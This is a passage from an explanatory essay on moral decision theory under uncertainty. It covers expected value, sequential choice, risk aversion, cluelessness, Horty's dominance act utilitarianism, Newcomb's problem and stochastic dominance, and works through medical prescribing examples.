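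The expected-value rule needs the further claim that utility rises in proportion to goodness. Better outcomes must have higher utility, but an outcome with twice the total welfare need not have twice the utility. Someone could accept every axiom and use the square root of welfare as her utility function, which would make her cautious about gambles. John Broome interprets utility as a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, which would supply the missing claim, but the theorems do not require that interpretation.

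### Choices in sequence

So far Jill has made only one choice. If she can test John before prescribing, the value of the test depends on what she will do with the result. Card and Smith write the value of an act's consequences as a sum over time, in which each period counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only immediate consequences matter, and if γ is 1, all times matter equally.

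Engineers and economists solve such problems with an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*V(x)* = max over *a* of [ *r(x, a)* + γ × Σ *P(y | x, a)* × *V(y)* ], where the sum is over the next situations *y*.

Here *x* is the agent's present situation, *r(x, a)* is the immediate value of act *a*, and *P(y | x, a)* is the probability that *a* leads to situation *y*. *V(y)* is the value of reaching *y* if she makes the best choices from then on. (Engineers call *x* and *y* "states", but the agent's acts influence them, unlike the states in the drug table.) She solves the equation backwards, starting with the last choice.

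Suppose a blood test identifies either type correctly in 90 per cent of patients, and the delay and discomfort cost 5 points. Set γ at 1. After a result of type 1, B has an expected value of 90 and A has 80, so Jill would prescribe B. After a result of type 2, she would prescribe C, which also has an expected value of 90. The two results are equally likely, so the value of testing first is

−5 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 85.

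Prescribing A without testing has an expected value of only 80, so she should test. If the test were right for only 70 per cent of patients, she would prescribe A whatever the result, so testing would reduce the expected value to 80 − 5 = 75.

The discount factor can also change which act is best. If γ is 0.9, the more accurate test is worth −5 + 0.9 × 90 = 76, and she should prescribe A immediately. A consequentialist who thinks a cure next week is as good as a cure today has no reason to set γ below 1 in this example. But over an endless future, an undiscounted sum may be infinite, and the equation may then fail to rank the acts.

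The equation also assumes that Jill will choose well at the second step. If she knows that she will lose her nerve and prescribe A whatever the test result, testing is worth 75. Whether she should then skip the test is part of a separate debate about how agents should treat their own future failings.

Card and Smith treat the choice of a whole policy, a plan for every situation that might arise, as a form of rule consequentialism. They note that when there are finitely many situations and acts, this choice has the same form as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares the reward-maximising agents of reinforcement learning to act utilitarians. An act consequentialist can also use the model, because if the agent is free to choose at every step, the best policy consists of acts that each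 have the highest expected value, given the choices that follow.

### Values that may not fit one scale

The calculations above put a cure, relief, death and the discomfort of a blood test on one scale. Some goods are hard to compare this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is any good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more or less good than a happy libertine's. The two lives may not be equally good either. If they were, slightly improving the monk's life would make it better than the libertine's, which many people would not accept.

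Such cases conflict with expansion consistency, one of the axioms for permissible choice. It says that if two options are both permissible, adding others must leave both permissible or neither. Suppose an agent is permitted to bring about either the monk's life or the libertine's, and then gets a third option, a slightly better monk's life. The original monk's life is no longer permissible, because the new option is clearly better, but the libertine's life still is. A defender of expected utility can reply that the scale comes from the pattern of permissible choices, so nobody has to measure the two lives against each other beforehand. But that reply assumes that permissible choices satisfy the axioms, which the critic denies.

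A more modest reply is that people who disagree about the scale can still reach many of the same verdicts. At even odds, for example, drug A is best whether the relief it brings is worth 75 or 95. Refusing to weigh two goods against each other also causes problems. An agent who thinks no amount of convenience can make up for any risk to life can never drive a friend to the airport.

Sven Ove Hansson and other critics doubt that expected utility can account for every moral consideration, including the significance of risks that never lead to harm. In a case of Zimmerman's, the doctor tosses a coin to choose between the two uncertain roads and arrives in 25 minutes. Her patient is unharmed, but he can reasonably be angry that she gambled with his health. Under the expected-value rule, her choice is wrong only because the gamble had a lower expected value. The rule does not count exposing him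 to risk as a wrong done to him.

Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley suggest a way to include the patient's complaint in the calculation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. They include facts about chances in the outcomes, so that escaping harm after a serious risk can be worse than never having been at risk. This makes the table harder to use, because the value in each cell now depends partly on the probabilities.

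### Aversion to risk

Someone could accept a single scale and still think the rule leads to too much risk-taking. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a reasonable agent may care about the spread of the possible outcomes and how bad the worst one is, as well as their average. In her alternative calculation, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. This gives ordinary expected utility when *r(p)* = *p*. A cautious agent might instead use *r(p)* = *p*², in which case drug B scores 100*p*² and beats A only when *p* is above about 0.89, rather than 0.8.

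An agent who maximised the expected square root of value would have the same threshold, since 10*p* exceeds √80 at the same point. She would satisfy all the axioms. Her choices would differ from those of Buchak's agent only in more complicated cases.

Suppose Jill can prescribe either A or a new drug, and the choice makes no difference for half of all patients. For the other half, A gives 80, while the new drug gives 100 with a probability of 0.92 and otherwise 0. Jill cannot tell which half John belongs to. In the first version, patients for whom the choice makes no difference get 80 from either drug. With squared probabilities, the new drug scores 0.96² × 80 + 0.46² × 20, or about 78, so she prescribes A, which guarantees 80. In the second version, patients for whom the choice makes no difference die whichever drug they take. The new drug then scores 0.46² × 100, or about 21, and A scores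 0.5² × 80 = 20, so she prescribes the new drug.

The two versions differ only in what happens to patients whom her choice cannot affect. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, she should ignore states in which both drugs have the same outcome, so she should choose the same drug in both versions. The square-root agent chooses the new drug both times, as does anyone who maximises expected value. Buchak's agent can answer that she cares about a guarantee, which depends on a drug's outcomes across all the states together, and that A offers one in the first version but neither drug does in the second.

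Her answer is somewhat persuasive when the risk falls on one person. Mason, who favours a prospective standard, allows that a reasonable agent might sometimes choose the act with the least bad worst outcome, such as when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The answer is less persuasive for a clinic choosing a drug for 10,000 such patients with independent risks. In the first version of the case, the new drug would almost certainly give them a better total, with an average near 86 rather than 80, so even a cautious clinic should prefer it. Gambles with tiny probabilities of enormous value raise a different problem for the rule, which Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses stochastic dominance to address.

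### Ignorance of the long run

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman objected that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs the argument from three premises: we cannot foresee these effects, they determine what a consequentialist ought to do, and an adequate moral theory cannot rest on reasons beyond our grasp. For example, a doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago seems to have done something good, but the woman might have been an ancestor of Hitler. Smart hoped that the effects of most acts die away like ripples on a pond. Lenman thought this unlikely, because small changes in what we do affect which people will exist.

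The expected-value rule offers a reply to the second premise because it counts unknown effects only in proportion to their probability. Suppose that saving a child will eventually lead to either a million other lives saved or a million lost. If the two are equally likely, the expected long-run effect is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0. That leaves the value of the child's life, so the rule favors saving the child.

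Lenman doubted that ignorance entitles anyone to treat two possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves defends doing so when the evidence for each is the same. If someone can pick up a pen with either hand, one choice may lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but she has no more reason to expect this from one hand than from the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we may ignore it.

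The cancellation has to be very exact. If the probability of saving the million lives were 0.5001 rather than 0.5, the expected long-run effect would be a gain of 200 lives, and at 0.4999 it would be a loss of 200. Either effect would far outweigh saving the one child. Perfect symmetry prevents this in the pen case, but Greaves also describes cases of complex cluelessness, in which there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. For example, preventing deaths from malaria may leave the world with a larger population for a long time. There are reasons to think this would be good and reasons to think it would be bad, and it is hard to see why they should balance perfectly.

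Chappell replies that unknowable effects cannot guide anyone, so the visible reason to save the child stands until a sceptic shows that some other estimate is better. He adds that greater stakes elsewhere do not make one life less important. Both points are convincing in the pen case but less so in the malaria case, because there the agent has evidence about the larger population. To keep valuing the act at one life, she needs a reason to judge that, on this evidence, the other effects have a net expected value of zero.

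Another response is to replace exact probabilities with a range. If the probability of saving the million lives ranges from 0.4999 to 0.5001, the expected value of saving the child ranges from −199 to 201 lives. Greaves tentatively concludes that it may then be indeterminate what the agent ought to do. Some theories permit any act that comes out best on at least one probability in the range, and Andreas Mogensen worries that they would permit almost everything. Others give a definite answer by requiring the agent to avoid options whose probabilities are unclear. By contrast, Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, takes probabilities to be personal judgments and holds that utilitarian theory needs no distinction between unclear probabilities and ordinary risk. On his approach, the agent can always assign a number to the effects of a larger population, although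 two careful people may choose numbers with opposite signs.

Agents might also stop calculating and follow a rule of thumb, such as saving lives where they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would still need to know which rules of thumb have good long-run effects. Experience can show which methods work well over months or years, but nobody gets feedback on effects that are centuries away.

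## The dominance rule: rejecting acts that another act beats

The dominance rule excludes an act only when some alternative is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so people who disagree about them may still agree that one act dominates another. In *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* (2011), the philosopher John Horty notes that Leonard Savage in 1951 described a version of this test as the "one unquestionably appropriate criterion" for preferring some acts to others under uncertainty.

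To apply the rule to the drug table, Jill only has to rank the drugs for each type of patient. The rule excludes drug D whether A's relief is worth 80 and D's 70 or the figures are 99 and 1. She doesn't have to compare outcomes across columns, for instance by asking whether a cure for a type 1 patient is better than relief for a type 2 patient. The expected-value rule requires that comparison, along with the size of every gap and the probabilities. If Jill can't rank two outcomes, as with the monk's life and the libertine's, then neither act is at least as good as the other in that state. Neither act then dominates the other, so the rule still works but permits more acts.

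Suppose a fifth drug works exactly as well as A for type 1 patients and slightly less well for type 2. A dominates this drug, but not strictly, because the two are equally good for type 1. Jill would have no reason to prescribe it, and the dominance rule excludes it, but a rule that excluded only strictly dominated acts would allow it.

### Horty's dominance act utilitarianism

Horty gave the rule its most exact form in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), using stit logic, a logic of agency in branching time built on the phrase "sees to it that". Earlier logicians had usually held that something ought to be the case if it is true in all the best possible courses of events, and that an agent ought to do an act if it ought to be the case that she does it. In Horty's main counterexample, as described in Bartha's (2002) review of the book, a woman can keep five dollars or stake it on a coin toss,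 double or nothing. In the best course of events she bets and wins, so the earlier approach implies that she ought to bet, whatever the odds.

*Logics of agency* (2018), a set of slides from the EASSS summer school on agent systems, includes another of Horty's examples. Karen has $10,000 and offers it for a horse priced at $15,000. In the best outcome, the owner accepts, and she has the horse but is $10,000 poorer. She could also make sure she is $10,000 poorer by throwing the money away, but it doesn't follow that she ought to, because an agent may be able to secure one feature of the best outcome without securing what makes it best.

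Horty's theory compares acts instead. It begins with a tree of moments, with a single past and a branching future. A history is one complete path through the tree, and each history has a numerical value. An act *K* is a set of histories that pass through the moment *m* at which the agent chooses. Doing *K* confines the future to that set, but the agent cannot select a particular history within it. Other agents may also be choosing at *m*, and a state *S* is one possible combination of their choices. A state is also a set of histories, and *K* ∩ *S* contains the histories in which the agent does *K* while the others do *S*. The theory requires every act to be possible together with every state.

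The ordering of acts starts from an ordering of sets of histories:

*X* ≤ *Y* if and only if Value(*h*) ≤ Value(*h′*) for every *h* in *X* and every *h′* in *Y*.

Horty then compares acts one state at a time:

*K* ⪯ *K′* if and only if *K* ∩ *S* ≤ *K′* ∩ *S* for every state *S*.

An act *K′* dominates *K* if *K* ⪯ *K′* holds and *K′* ⪯ *K* does not. Horty calls this "strongly dominates". An act is optimal if no available act dominates it, and dominance act utilitarianism counts exactly the optimal acts as right. If the agent has finitely many acts available, she ought to see to it that *A* if and only if *A* is true in every history under every optimal act.

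### A tree with numbers

Jill has another patient, Ruth, who has an itchy rash. At six o'clock Jill chooses between a tablet, an injection and a cream. At the same moment a nurse decides whether to give Ruth supper, which would weaken the tablet. Jill and the nurse cannot consult each other. Six histories pass through this moment, one for each combination of choices, and the table gives their values.

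| Jill's act | Nurse gives supper | Nurse withholds supper |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 64 | 100 |
| Injection | 80 | 80 |
| Cream | 70 | 70 |

The injection dominates the cream because its value is 80 in both states and the cream's is 70. The tablet is worse than both other treatments if Ruth eats and better than both if she doesn't, so it neither dominates nor is dominated. The tablet and the injection are therefore the optimal acts. If both stop the itching by midnight, with or without supper, and the cream does not, then Jill ought to see to it that the itching stops by midnight. But she has no obligation to prescribe the tablet and none to prescribe the injection.

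Some choices have no optimal act. Suppose a donor will give a hospital as many dollars as Jill names, with no upper limit, and more money is always better. Whatever number she names, a larger one dominates it, so the rule as first stated would permit nothing. Yet it seems clear that she ought to name more than 1,000. Horty's full definition gives this result. It requires that for every act that fails to ensure *A*, there is a second act that dominates it and ensures *A*, and that every act at least as good as the second also ensures *A*. Naming 1,001 dominates naming any number up to 1,000, and every act at least as good as naming 1,001 also involves naming more than 1,000.

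### Chance within a state

The first formula makes the ordering very cautious. Suppose that when Ruth has eaten, the injection occasionally causes a reaction that lowers its value to 60. The cell for the injection with supper then contains two histories, worth 80 and 60, and chance decides between them. The injection dominates the cream only if both histories are worth at least 70, so the cream becomes optimal. Jill also loses her obligation to see to it that the itching stops, because her optimal acts no longer all ensure it.

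Horty's theory contains no probabilities, so it makes no difference how rare the reaction is. The theory cannot average an act's results, so it has to compare every history with every other. Savage's 1951 version of the test compares the *expected* income of each act within each state. If the reaction happens once in a million injections, the average value of the injection with supper is 79.99998, and Savage's test would still favour it. In Horty's theory, even an improved injection, one point better with or without the reaction, would not dominate the original, because its worse result, 61, is below the original's better result, 80. For the same reason, an act whose result in some state depends on chance does not count as at least as good as itself.

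The rule is this cautious partly because it counts only other agents' choices as states. Suppose a woman will get $10 on heads and $5 on tails if she bets, and $6 on heads and $2 on tails if she doesn't. Betting is better whichever way the coin lands. If another person chooses which face to show, the two faces are separate states, and betting dominates. If someone tosses the coin, Horty's original theory puts both faces in a single state, and betting no longer dominates, because betting could yield $5 and not betting could yield $6. In *Decisions in Branching Time*, Bartha therefore proposes counting a chance process as part of the state too if it operates at the moment of choice and independently of the agent. He does not extend this to a coin that the woman tosses only if she bets, because there is no toss to hold fixed if she declines.

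Jill's original problem does not fit the 2001 theory either, because a tree of open futures does not represent ignorance about the present. John's type is settled before she chooses, so it is the same in every history that passes through the moment of her choice. If he is of type 1, the table has only the type 1 column, and drug B is the only optimal act, as under the objective rule.

*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) adds that kind of ignorance. In its subjective ordering, one act ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as good in every state at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from her own. Jill cannot tell a moment at which John is of type 1 from one at which he is of type 2, so the comparison again covers both columns, and drugs A, B and C are all permissible. This comparison requires a way to identify "giving drug B" as the same kind of act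 at different moments, which Horty and Pacuit (2017) treat explicitly in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*.

### Judging by the state that obtains

Suppose Jill gives Ruth the injection and the nurse withholds supper. The next morning, it is natural to say that the tablet would have been the right choice. Horty's second theory, which he calls orthodox act utilitarianism, implies the same. It compares Jill's acts only in the actual state, so the tablet, with a value of 100, is right and the injection is wrong. If the nurse had given supper, the injection would have been right and the tablet wrong.

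Horty finds this way of judging acts in much of the earlier literature. In 1965, Allan Gibbard evaluated each agent's choice on an assumption about what the other would do. J. Howard Sobel defended him in 1968, arguing that act utilitarianism gives no verdict without such assumptions. The dominance theory is a counterexample because it gives verdicts without them, although it may permit several acts where the orthodox theory permits one.

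When an act and a state fix a single outcome, the orthodox theory agrees with the objective rule. The two can disagree when the outcome still depends on chance. If Ruth has eaten, the injection may be worth 80 or 60, while the cream is worth 70. Neither act dominates the other in that state, so both are right on the orthodox theory, even if Jill gave the injection and it went well. On the objective rule, that good result makes the cream the wrong choice. Horty's orthodox theory has the advantage of not needing a fact about how an injection nobody gave would have turned out, the kind of fact Hájek doubts. It still needs a simpler counterfactual, that the nurse would have made the same choice if Jill had made a different one.

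Both theories have intuitive support, and in 2011 Horty tried to combine them. His perspectival act utilitarianism judges an act from the standpoint of a particular moment, which may be before, at or after the time of the act. The act is right from that standpoint if no available act dominates it across the states that are still possible then. At six o'clock, the nurse might do either thing, so the injection is right from that standpoint. By morning only one state is still possible, and from that standpoint the injection is wrong. The two verdicts don't conflict, because they are made from different standpoints.

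Horty's perspectival account avoids the complaint in Zimmerman's story, where Jill's friend lists three obligations and she cannot tell which counts. Only one of Horty's standpoints is open to her when she chooses. But these standpoints differ in time, not in knowledge. Suppose the nurse had decided a minute before six without telling anyone. The nurse's decision would then be settled, and the injection would count as wrong even from Jill's standpoint when she chooses, though nothing she could observe had changed. The account explains why hindsight changes our judgment of a choice whose result was still open, but it would need something like the subjective ordering to explain why ignorance also matters.

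The two standpoints also lead to different judgments about groups. The nurses with the two valves face the same values as Whiff and Poof, two agents in an example Horty discusses: 10 if both act, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Neither opening a valve nor leaving it shut dominates the other, so at the time of choice each nurse may do either. If only one opens her valve, the patient dies although both nurses acted rightly by the dominance theory. By the orthodox theory, both acted wrongly in that case, because each would have done better to switch. But like the objective rule, the orthodox theory still allows both to leave their valves shut.

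Horty also considers whether a group can act rightly while one of its members acts wrongly. Suppose a nurse can check a dose or skip the check, while a pharmacist prepares it carefully or carelessly. If she checks, the outcome is worth 1 whatever the pharmacist does. If she skips the check, it is worth 1 if the pharmacist was careful and 0 otherwise. When she skips it and the pharmacist is careful, the pair achieve the best possible value, so the group's action is right. Donald Regan and Frank Jackson both held that each member must then have acted rightly too, which is true on the orthodox theory. On the dominance theory, the nurse acted wrongly, because checking is as good as skipping if the pharmacist is careful and better if the pharmacist is careless. The dominance theory is more convincing here, since she took a pointless risk and was lucky.

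### States the act does not affect

Dominance reasoning can recommend bad acts if the agent's choice affects which state occurs. Suppose every drug that might help Ruth tastes bad, which makes the outcome 1 point worse, and her table is divided into "Ruth recovers" and "Ruth does not recover". Giving no drug is then better by 1 point in both columns, so it dominates every treatment. The argument fails because treating Ruth changes how likely she is to recover.

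By Horty's informal test, a fact is causally independent of an agent's acts if something other than those acts guarantees it. He counts the simultaneous choices of other agents as independent and, as a first approximation, leaves out nature and later choices. David Lewis proposed a broader kind of state, which *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes as a full specification of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Such a state could include Ruth's chances of recovery with and without each drug, but not her recovery itself.

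Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, tests whether causal independence is enough for the dominance rule to apply. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The day before, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In this version all the money goes to a hospital, so that the question is one for a consequentialist.

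| Act | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, and nothing the agent does now can change what the predictor did yesterday, so on a causal understanding of states, taking both strictly dominates. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, traces the simplest argument for taking both to the general principle that nobody should choose an act she knows to be worse for her than some identifiable alternative. Because the alternative must be identifiable, the analogous principle for patients does not rule out prescribing drug A. Jill knows that A is worse for John than one of the other drugs, but she doesn't know which.

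Agents who take only the closed box nearly always do better. If an agent treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, the average value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while the average value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Columns headed "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" would also block the dominance argument, because taking one box gives $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both gives $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. But whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent now does, so these columns fail the causal test just as Ruth's recovery did.

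Allan Gibbard and William Harper built the causal test into expected value. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula as

*U(A)* = Σ *prob(A* □→ *S)* × *D(S)*, summed over the possible results *S*,

where *A* □→ *S* means that *S* would be the case if the agent did *A*, and *D(S)* is how desirable *S* is. If the agent has a credence of *q* that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any *q*. The expected-value rule defined for Jill's table gives the same answer, because it uses one probability for each state, whichever act she chooses.

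### Two copies of one program

Suppose two copies of one program control the two valves. They run the same deterministic code on the same input, so they always make the same choice. No history has one valve open and the other shut, which violates Horty's requirement that every act be possible together with every state. His theory therefore does not apply to the copies as two separate agents.

There are two ways to make it apply. One is to treat the copies as a single agent that opens both valves or neither. Opening them is then worth 10 and leaving them shut 6, so the rule requires opening. The other is to keep the mismatched cells, perhaps because a hardware fault might make one copy behave differently, and treat the choices as causally separate. The rule then permits either choice, as it did for the nurses. The first treatment is better for a designer choosing the code, because her choice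 determines both outputs. What one copy should do once both are running depends on whether the match between their outputs counts as a constraint on that copy's options.

When the copies' choices match, the dominance rule is still safe to follow here, though it rejects fewer acts than it could. The same is true of any two interchangeable copies that count the total good. If act *K* dominates act *L*, switching one copy from *L* to *K* cannot lower the total, and neither can then switching the other. The total is therefore at least as high when both copies do *K* as when both do *L*.

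Partial values change this. Suppose each copy controls a scarce drug on its own ward and counts only its own patient. If both share, each patient gains 3, and if both hoard, each gains 1. If only one hoards, its patient gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Hoarding dominates sharing for each copy, because its patient gains 4 rather than 3 if the other copy shares, and 1 rather than 0 if the other hoards. Yet two copies that act alike do worse by hoarding than by sharing. If each copy instead counts both patients, the total is 6 if both share, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so sharing dominates. Bartha objects in his review that Horty's single scale of value leaves no room for conflicts like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's interest works against the group's. That is a limitation for the study of conflict, but impartial consequentialists accept a single scale anyway.

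Newcomb's problem remains difficult even for an agent with impartial values, because the predictor and the chooser are not interchangeable. Suppose the predictor predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of her program. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that the same decision algorithm can exist in many places, including some earlier than the agent, and can affect what happens after each instance. On this view, the algorithm's output determines whether the million is in the box.

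A more cautious argument does not assume that the agent can influence the past. If a program cannot tell whether it is the copy in the predictor's computer or the one facing the boxes, the states should include both possibilities. Choosing one box adds $1,000,000 to what the hospital gets if the program is the predictor's copy, but choosing both adds $1,000 if it is facing the boxes, so neither choice dominates. The dominance argument for taking both boxes therefore depends on the agent knowing which copy it is, as well as on the past being fixed.

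### Does the rule permit too much?

Even when the states are properly specified, the rule may give an agent little guidance. It permits three of the four drugs in Jill's table. Adding states usually means that the rule excludes fewer acts. Suppose two acts never tie and each is equally likely to be better in any given state, independently of the other states. The probability that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two states and 1 in 512 with ten. A detailed description of a real problem may contain thousands of states, and a reckless act escapes exclusion if it is best in just one of them.

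The standard defence is that the rule should not settle what the agent's information leaves open. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the agent has probabilities, from uncertainty, where she has none. In Ruth's case, someone who wants a single answer could choose the injection because it has the best worst result, 80 against 70 for the cream and 64 for the tablet. Or she could treat the nurse's two choices as equally likely and choose the tablet, which averages 82 against 80 for the injection. Nothing in the table favours one method over the other.

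Assigning equal probabilities also makes the result depend on how someone divides the columns. Splitting "nurse gives supper" into a hot supper and a cold one, with the same values for both, creates three equally likely states. The tablet's average then falls to 76, and the injection has the highest average. The split doesn't affect the dominance rule, because repeating a column cannot change which acts are better in every column.

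Choosing by the worst result can also go wrong, because it can rank two acts equally when one dominates the other. If a bet pays $10 on heads and $5 on tails, and declining always leaves $5, betting dominates, but both acts have the same worst result. Bartha's *Decisions in Branching Time* includes an extension of Horty's theory to choices under ignorance, which compares worst results only when neither act dominates. Such an extension keeps every obligation that dominance supports and adds others. Stronger principles can therefore build on Horty's theory without overriding it, but the agent still needs a reason to adopt one of them.

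The defence depends on the agent really lacking probabilities. Horty acknowledges that many writers, following Frank Ramsey and Savage, think an agent's view of the possible outcomes can always be expressed as probabilities. If they are right, the rule never uses all the information the agent has. Others, in a tradition that includes Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961, resist reducing all uncertainty to a single numerical measure. Their view plausibly applies to the long-run effects of preventing malaria deaths, but not to the types of Jill's patients, because she knows how common each type is.

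Partial information can be enough to choose between acts when neither dominates. Suppose a bet on a fair coin will pay at least $9 on heads and at least $2 on tails, while declining leaves $5. The bet does not dominate declining, since it may pay as little as $2 on tails. But its expected value is at least 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = $5.50, so someone who knows this has good reason to bet. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) goes further by bringing both beliefs and expected utility into stit logic.

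Withholding a verdict also differs from granting permission. Horty's account of obligation withholds a verdict on the tablet, since it yields no obligation to prescribe it and none to avoid it. His account of right action and the dominance rule both grant permission, because they count every undominated act as right. Ignorance is a good reason to withhold a verdict but a weaker reason to call an act permissible. The difference is clearest for drug C, which the dominance rule permits even when C would kill 99 patients in 100 and B would cure 99 in 100. Stochastic dominance, which compares whole lotteries rather than outcomes in each state, would exclude C.

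## Stochastic dominance: comparing whole lotteries

Stochastic dominance compares acts by their lotteries, meaning their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, regardless of which state leads to which outcome. If drug B cures 99 patients in 100, drug C cures only 1 in 100, and the rest die, then John has a 0.99 chance of a cure with B and a 0.01 chance with C, so stochastic dominance excludes C.

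A lottery *X* stochastically dominates a lottery *Y* if and only if

Lottery *X* stochastically dominates lottery *Y* if P(*X* ≥ *x*) ≥ P(*Y* ≥ *x*) for every level of value *x*, and P(*X* ≥ *x*) > P(*Y* ≥ *x*) for at least one.

Economists call this relation first-order, because there are less demanding relations of the same kind. A fair coin gives a simple example.

| Act | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) |
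|---|---|---|
| *X* | 100 | 10 |
| *Y* | 0 | 100 |

*X* is better on heads and *Y* is better on tails, so neither act dominates the other state by state. Both have a 0.5 chance of reaching 100, but *X* is certain to reach at least 10, while *Y* has only a 0.5 chance. *X* is at least as likely as *Y* to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some, so it stochastically dominates *Y*.

### Probabilities without a scale

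The sizes of the gaps make no difference here, so *X* would still dominate if the 10 in the table were 1 or 99. The probabilities do matter, because if tails had a probability of 0.6, *Y* would have the better chance of reaching 100, and neither act would dominate. Unlike the dominance rule, the test also requires a comparison across columns, so Jill has to judge that a cure for a type 1 patient is as good as a cure for a type 2 patient.

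Because only the order of outcomes counts, people with very different attitudes to risk can agree. If the expectations exist, *X* dominates *Y* exactly when *X* has the higher expected utility for every utility function that increases with value. In the coin example, both expected utilities include 0.5 × *u*(100), but *X* adds 0.5 × *u*(10) while *Y* adds only 0.5 × *u*(0). Buchak's cautious agent, who violates the standard axioms, also never chooses a stochastically dominated act.

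Tarsney argues from ordinary dominance that stochastically dominated acts should be rejected. Heads and tails are equally likely, so swapping *Y*'s two outcomes leaves its lottery unchanged. After the swap, *Y* yields 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and *X* dominates it state by state, so it is impermissible. If an act's permissibility depends only on its lottery, the original *Y* is impermissible too. If 100 on tails is worth more to the agent than 100 on heads, the numbers in the table are wrong, and the corrected numbers may show no dominance.

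Stochastic dominance does not determine which probabilities to use. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong, taking one box dominates if the agent treats her choice as evidence of the prediction, and taking both dominates if she does not. As Tarsney notes, causal and evidential decision theorists both reject stochastically dominated acts, but disagree about which acts those are.

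### Tarsney's proposal

Nearly all decision theorists accept that a rational agent avoids stochastically dominated acts. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so that an act is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. He has found one earlier advocate of the view, Charles Manski.

By itself, stochastic dominance requires very little. At even odds, B and C offer the same lottery, and Jill may prescribe A, B or C. If B cures 99 patients in 100, she must not prescribe C but may still prescribe A, because A has a better chance than B of reaching 80. An agent may even choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. The standard axioms of expected utility permit this choice too, since they allow any utility function that increases with lives saved.

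Tarsney wants a weaker rule because of what the expected-value rule requires when tiny probabilities come with enormous stakes. Nick Bostrom estimates that the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If so, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing that future has an expected value of 10²² lives, and the expected-value rule requires an agent to take it rather than save a million people for certain. Tarsney thinks taking that chance should be optional.

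Stochastic dominance can also rank some acts that expected values cannot. Suppose one act has a 10 per cent chance of an infinitely good outcome and another has a 1 per cent chance, and both otherwise yield a value of 10. Both expected values are infinite, so the expected-value rule permits either act, but the first stochastically dominates the second. In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) would use the test as a backup in such cases, but he calls it absurd to leave two acts unranked whenever neither dominates. Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world will rarely face two acts where neither dominates.

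### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

A consequentialist who judges acts by the total value of the resulting world is uncertain about more than the effects of her choice. She also doesn't know how many conscious beings have lived, here or in other galaxies, or how well their lives have gone. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. He assumes that the background value is independent of her choice and adds to the value of whatever she does.

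Suppose she can do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. Without a background, neither option dominates, since the gamble has the better chance of reaching 2 and doing nothing has the better chance of reaching 0. With the background added, the gamble lets her reach a total *x* she would otherwise miss if the background falls short of *x* by less than 2 and she saves two lives. It makes her miss an *x* she would otherwise reach if the background exceeds *x* by less than 1 and she loses a life. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3 lives, the first case is more likely than the second at every *x*, and the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

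*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves a general theorem about this effect. If lotteries *X* and *Y* have finite expected values and E[*X*] > E[*Y*], then there is a random quantity *Z*, independent of both, such that *X* + *Z* stochastically dominates *Y* + *Z*. Adding further independent noise to *Z* preserves the dominance. Conversely, if some *Z* with a finite expected value produces dominance, *X* must have the higher expected value.

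The noise need not be implausibly large. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes accepting dominate declining. Its distribution is almost normal but has thicker tails. The theorem requires these because, in the far lower tail of a normal curve, the density rises so steeply that much more probability lies just above a given level than just below it, and the possible loss then outweighs the gain. The theorem establishes only that suitable noise exists for each pair of lotteries. Different pairs may need different noise, and the theorem does not show whether an agent's real uncertainty is suitable.

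Tarsney's figures show how close the two rules can come. He uses a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve whose tails shrink at a constant rate. Well below its centre, the probability that the background is below *x* is

*F(x)* = ½ × e^(*x*/*r*),

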